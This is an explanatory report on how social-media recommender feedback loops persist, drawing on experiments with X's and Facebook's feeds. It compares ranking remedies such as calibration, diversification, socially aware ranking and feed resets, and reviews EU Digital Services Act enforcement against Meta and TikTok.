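The best evidence on which accounts people follow comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active American users of X and randomly assigned each to the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks. Roughly three quarters of the 4,965 who completed the study had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

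| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other side | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points (not significant) |

The first three rows are in standard deviations, and the last is in percentage points. If switching the algorithm off had undone its effect on views, the estimate in the last column would have been about −0.12. The actual estimate was slightly positive, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 (calculated from its p-value), so a full reversal within seven weeks is very unlikely for these users.

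However, the two columns describe different people, and nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average, and may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as a desire for control. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on social and demographic characteristics, but they say that unmeasured differences could contribute to it.

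The most likely explanation is the accounts people followed. Users whose algorithm was switched on became more likely to follow conservative political activists, but switching it off did not lead people to unfollow them. Gauthier and colleagues also compared the chronological feeds that participants saw or would have seen at the end. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had been switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. A chronological feed doesn't use the model's record, so this difference must come from the accounts people followed. The estimate is uncertain because only 599 participants in the whole study supplied feed data at the end.

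This finding may explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Participants in those experiments kept following the accounts they had started following while the algorithm was running. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that people felt warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other after reading posts chosen for engagement, but that it is unclear whether such effects last.

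The X experiment is stronger evidence that a shift can last than that a gap between groups can last. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents, so the gap between their feeds narrowed from 47.0 to 44.9 percentage points. Views seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, which would widen the gap in attitudes, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

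### Showing heavily exposed users less of one kind of content

A platform can also act directly on the feed. In the Facebook experiment mentioned earlier, Kalimeris and colleagues used a classifier to find videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. They selected users for whom these videos averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week. The recommender multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and kept the normal ranking for another 37,000.

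The two groups saw about the same amount of borderline content at first, but over three weeks the treated users saw less and less of it than the others. The treated users also liked, commented on and otherwise interacted with videos up to 2% more. At least for these users, the recommender had been showing more borderline content before the demotion than was good for engagement.

Multiplying a score by 0.1 takes effect immediately, so the growing difference may mean that the loop had begun to run in reverse. As treated users saw fewer borderline videos, they had fewer chances to respond to them, and the model had less evidence for recommending more. Kalimeris and colleagues did not test this explanation or report measurements from after the three weeks. Demotion doesn't erase the record of users' past responses, so exposure could rise again once the multiplier is gone.

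### Weakening other parts of the loop

Other remedies act on different links, and most leave at least one source of persistence untouched.

| Remedy | What it weakens | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Slower updating | The effect of new behaviour on the model's record | The old record, for longer |
| Exploration | The effect of the record on exposure | Follows, tastes and most of the record |
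| Calibrated ranking | The exaggeration of small leads | Differences already in the record |
| Diverse ranking | The concentration of each user's list | The gap, if each list widens within its own subject |
| Socially aware ranking | The effect of a user's own record on exposure | Differences between separate social circles |
| Feed reset | The record itself | Tastes, and usually follows |
| Non-profiled feed | The use of the record in ranking | Follows and tastes |

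**Slower updating.** Kalimeris and colleagues considered it infeasible to change the learning rate of a live system, so they tested slower updating in simulation. One schedule cut the step size to half its original value after 20 steps, a third after 40, and so on. Over 200 steps, this adds up to about 59 full-sized steps. User preferences grew more slowly and recommendations stayed more varied, but the paper's proof that preferences keep growing holds for any learning rate. Slower updating also makes it harder for people like Nadia to change their feed, because old behaviour counts for longer.

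The reachability results suggest that exploration, or recommending some items at random, modestly increases users' control. But a small amount of exploration doesn't necessarily close a gap between users. In De Pasquale and colleagues' model, random content left the groups far apart and reduced engagement.

**Calibrated and diverse ranking.** A calibrated ranking gives each topic the same share of the feed as it has in the user's history, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$ in the two-group model. In the earlier case, a 4-point gap in taste had grown to 8 points in clicks and 12 in exposure, with half of all clicks following the feed. If the platform then introduced calibration, the exposure gap would fall to 8 points at once, then to 6, 5 and 4.5, and would settle at 4. If the groups' tastes had meanwhile drifted to 7 points apart, the exposure gap would settle at 7, because calibration removes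 only the feed's exaggeration of the difference in taste.

Diverse ranking narrows a gap only if it gives both groups some of the same content. Replacing a fifth of each feed with the same mix would reduce a 20-point gap to 16. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that found lists can become more diverse without a severe loss of accuracy, and sometimes with a gain. But those studies did not follow how users responded over time. *Improving Reachability and Navigability in Recommender Systems* (2015) found that simple diversification made more items reachable through links from one recommended item to another.

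**Socially aware ranking.** Schüepp and colleagues propose matching content to the average opinion of a user's social circle instead of the user's own. The circle includes everyone who can influence the user through at most $d$ links. If $d$ is zero, the recommender uses only the user's own opinion. Raising $d$ has a similar effect to lowering $w$ in the two-group model, because more of each feed depends on other people.

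The simulation included 600 users and 50 creators whose opinions influenced one another. With $d = 0$, users gathered in distinct clusters around creators. With $d = 6$, the clusters largely dissolved, but satisfaction fell substantially. The best balance was at $d = 3$, where clustering dropped sharply and satisfaction stayed high. Another simulation with $d = 3$ used a real network of 4,039 Facebook users, but their opinions and reactions were simulated.

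The model defines satisfaction as how close the content is to the user's opinion, so any departure from the closest match lowers satisfaction by definition, even if real users would enjoy the variety. The best value of $d$ depends on the network. Three links might reach most people in a tightly connected network but only like-minded people in one with isolated communities.

**Feed resets.** Resetting a feed clears the model's record, but the gap can return if the groups' tastes still differ. With the settings from the calibration example and the original ranking, a reset would cut the exposure gap from 12 points to zero, but the gap would grow back to 3 points after one round and about 9 after five. It would return sooner if users kept their old follows. A useful trial would therefore compare feeds some weeks after the reset as well as on the first day, and include a group that also cleared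 its follows. None of the experiments described here tested a reset on real users.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a way to stop a platform from using their record. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, and Article 27 requires transparency and user control over recommender systems (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*).

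The effect of a non-profiled feed on a gap between groups depends on the form it takes. If everyone in a country saw the same list of popular videos, the gap would disappear, but so would all other differences between their feeds. A chronological feed would preserve any gap in which accounts the groups follow, which is why the X experiment gives little reason to expect a quick reversal. People also have to choose such a feed, and only 24% of participants in that experiment had been using the chronological one, which was not the default.

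The choice must also last. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom that Meta had broken these rules by returning Facebook and Instagram users to a profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between sections. The court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice and make the option easy to find. SpaceDaily reported a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €5 million.

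Meta changed its apps in the Netherlands on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users did not see the changes until at least mid-March. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) left the order in force and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The court considered the earlier maximum too weak an incentive, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri notes that a ruling for Meta could restore the version used in the rest of the EU, and that by the end of July the European Commission had not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3), on which the case depended.

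Official audits provide limited assurance that such controls work. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares the audits that the DSA requires. YouTube's auditors said they compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and found an effect. TikTok's auditors said they could not get enough evidence to tell whether its recommendations had changed appropriately throughout the audit period. Neither check would show how much of an existing gap between users remains after a user changes a setting.

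The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their recommenders create. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do this for the "rabbit hole effect" of its "For You" feed. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a feedback loop in which interacting with one kind of content brings more of it. The Commission is concerned about repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image.

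Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the relevant duties are in Articles 34 and 35. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called the findings the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok can still respond to the evidence, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue. The case concerns harm to individual users, so TikTok could satisfy the Commission by limiting runs of harmful videos without reducing the differences between groups in the rest of their feeds.
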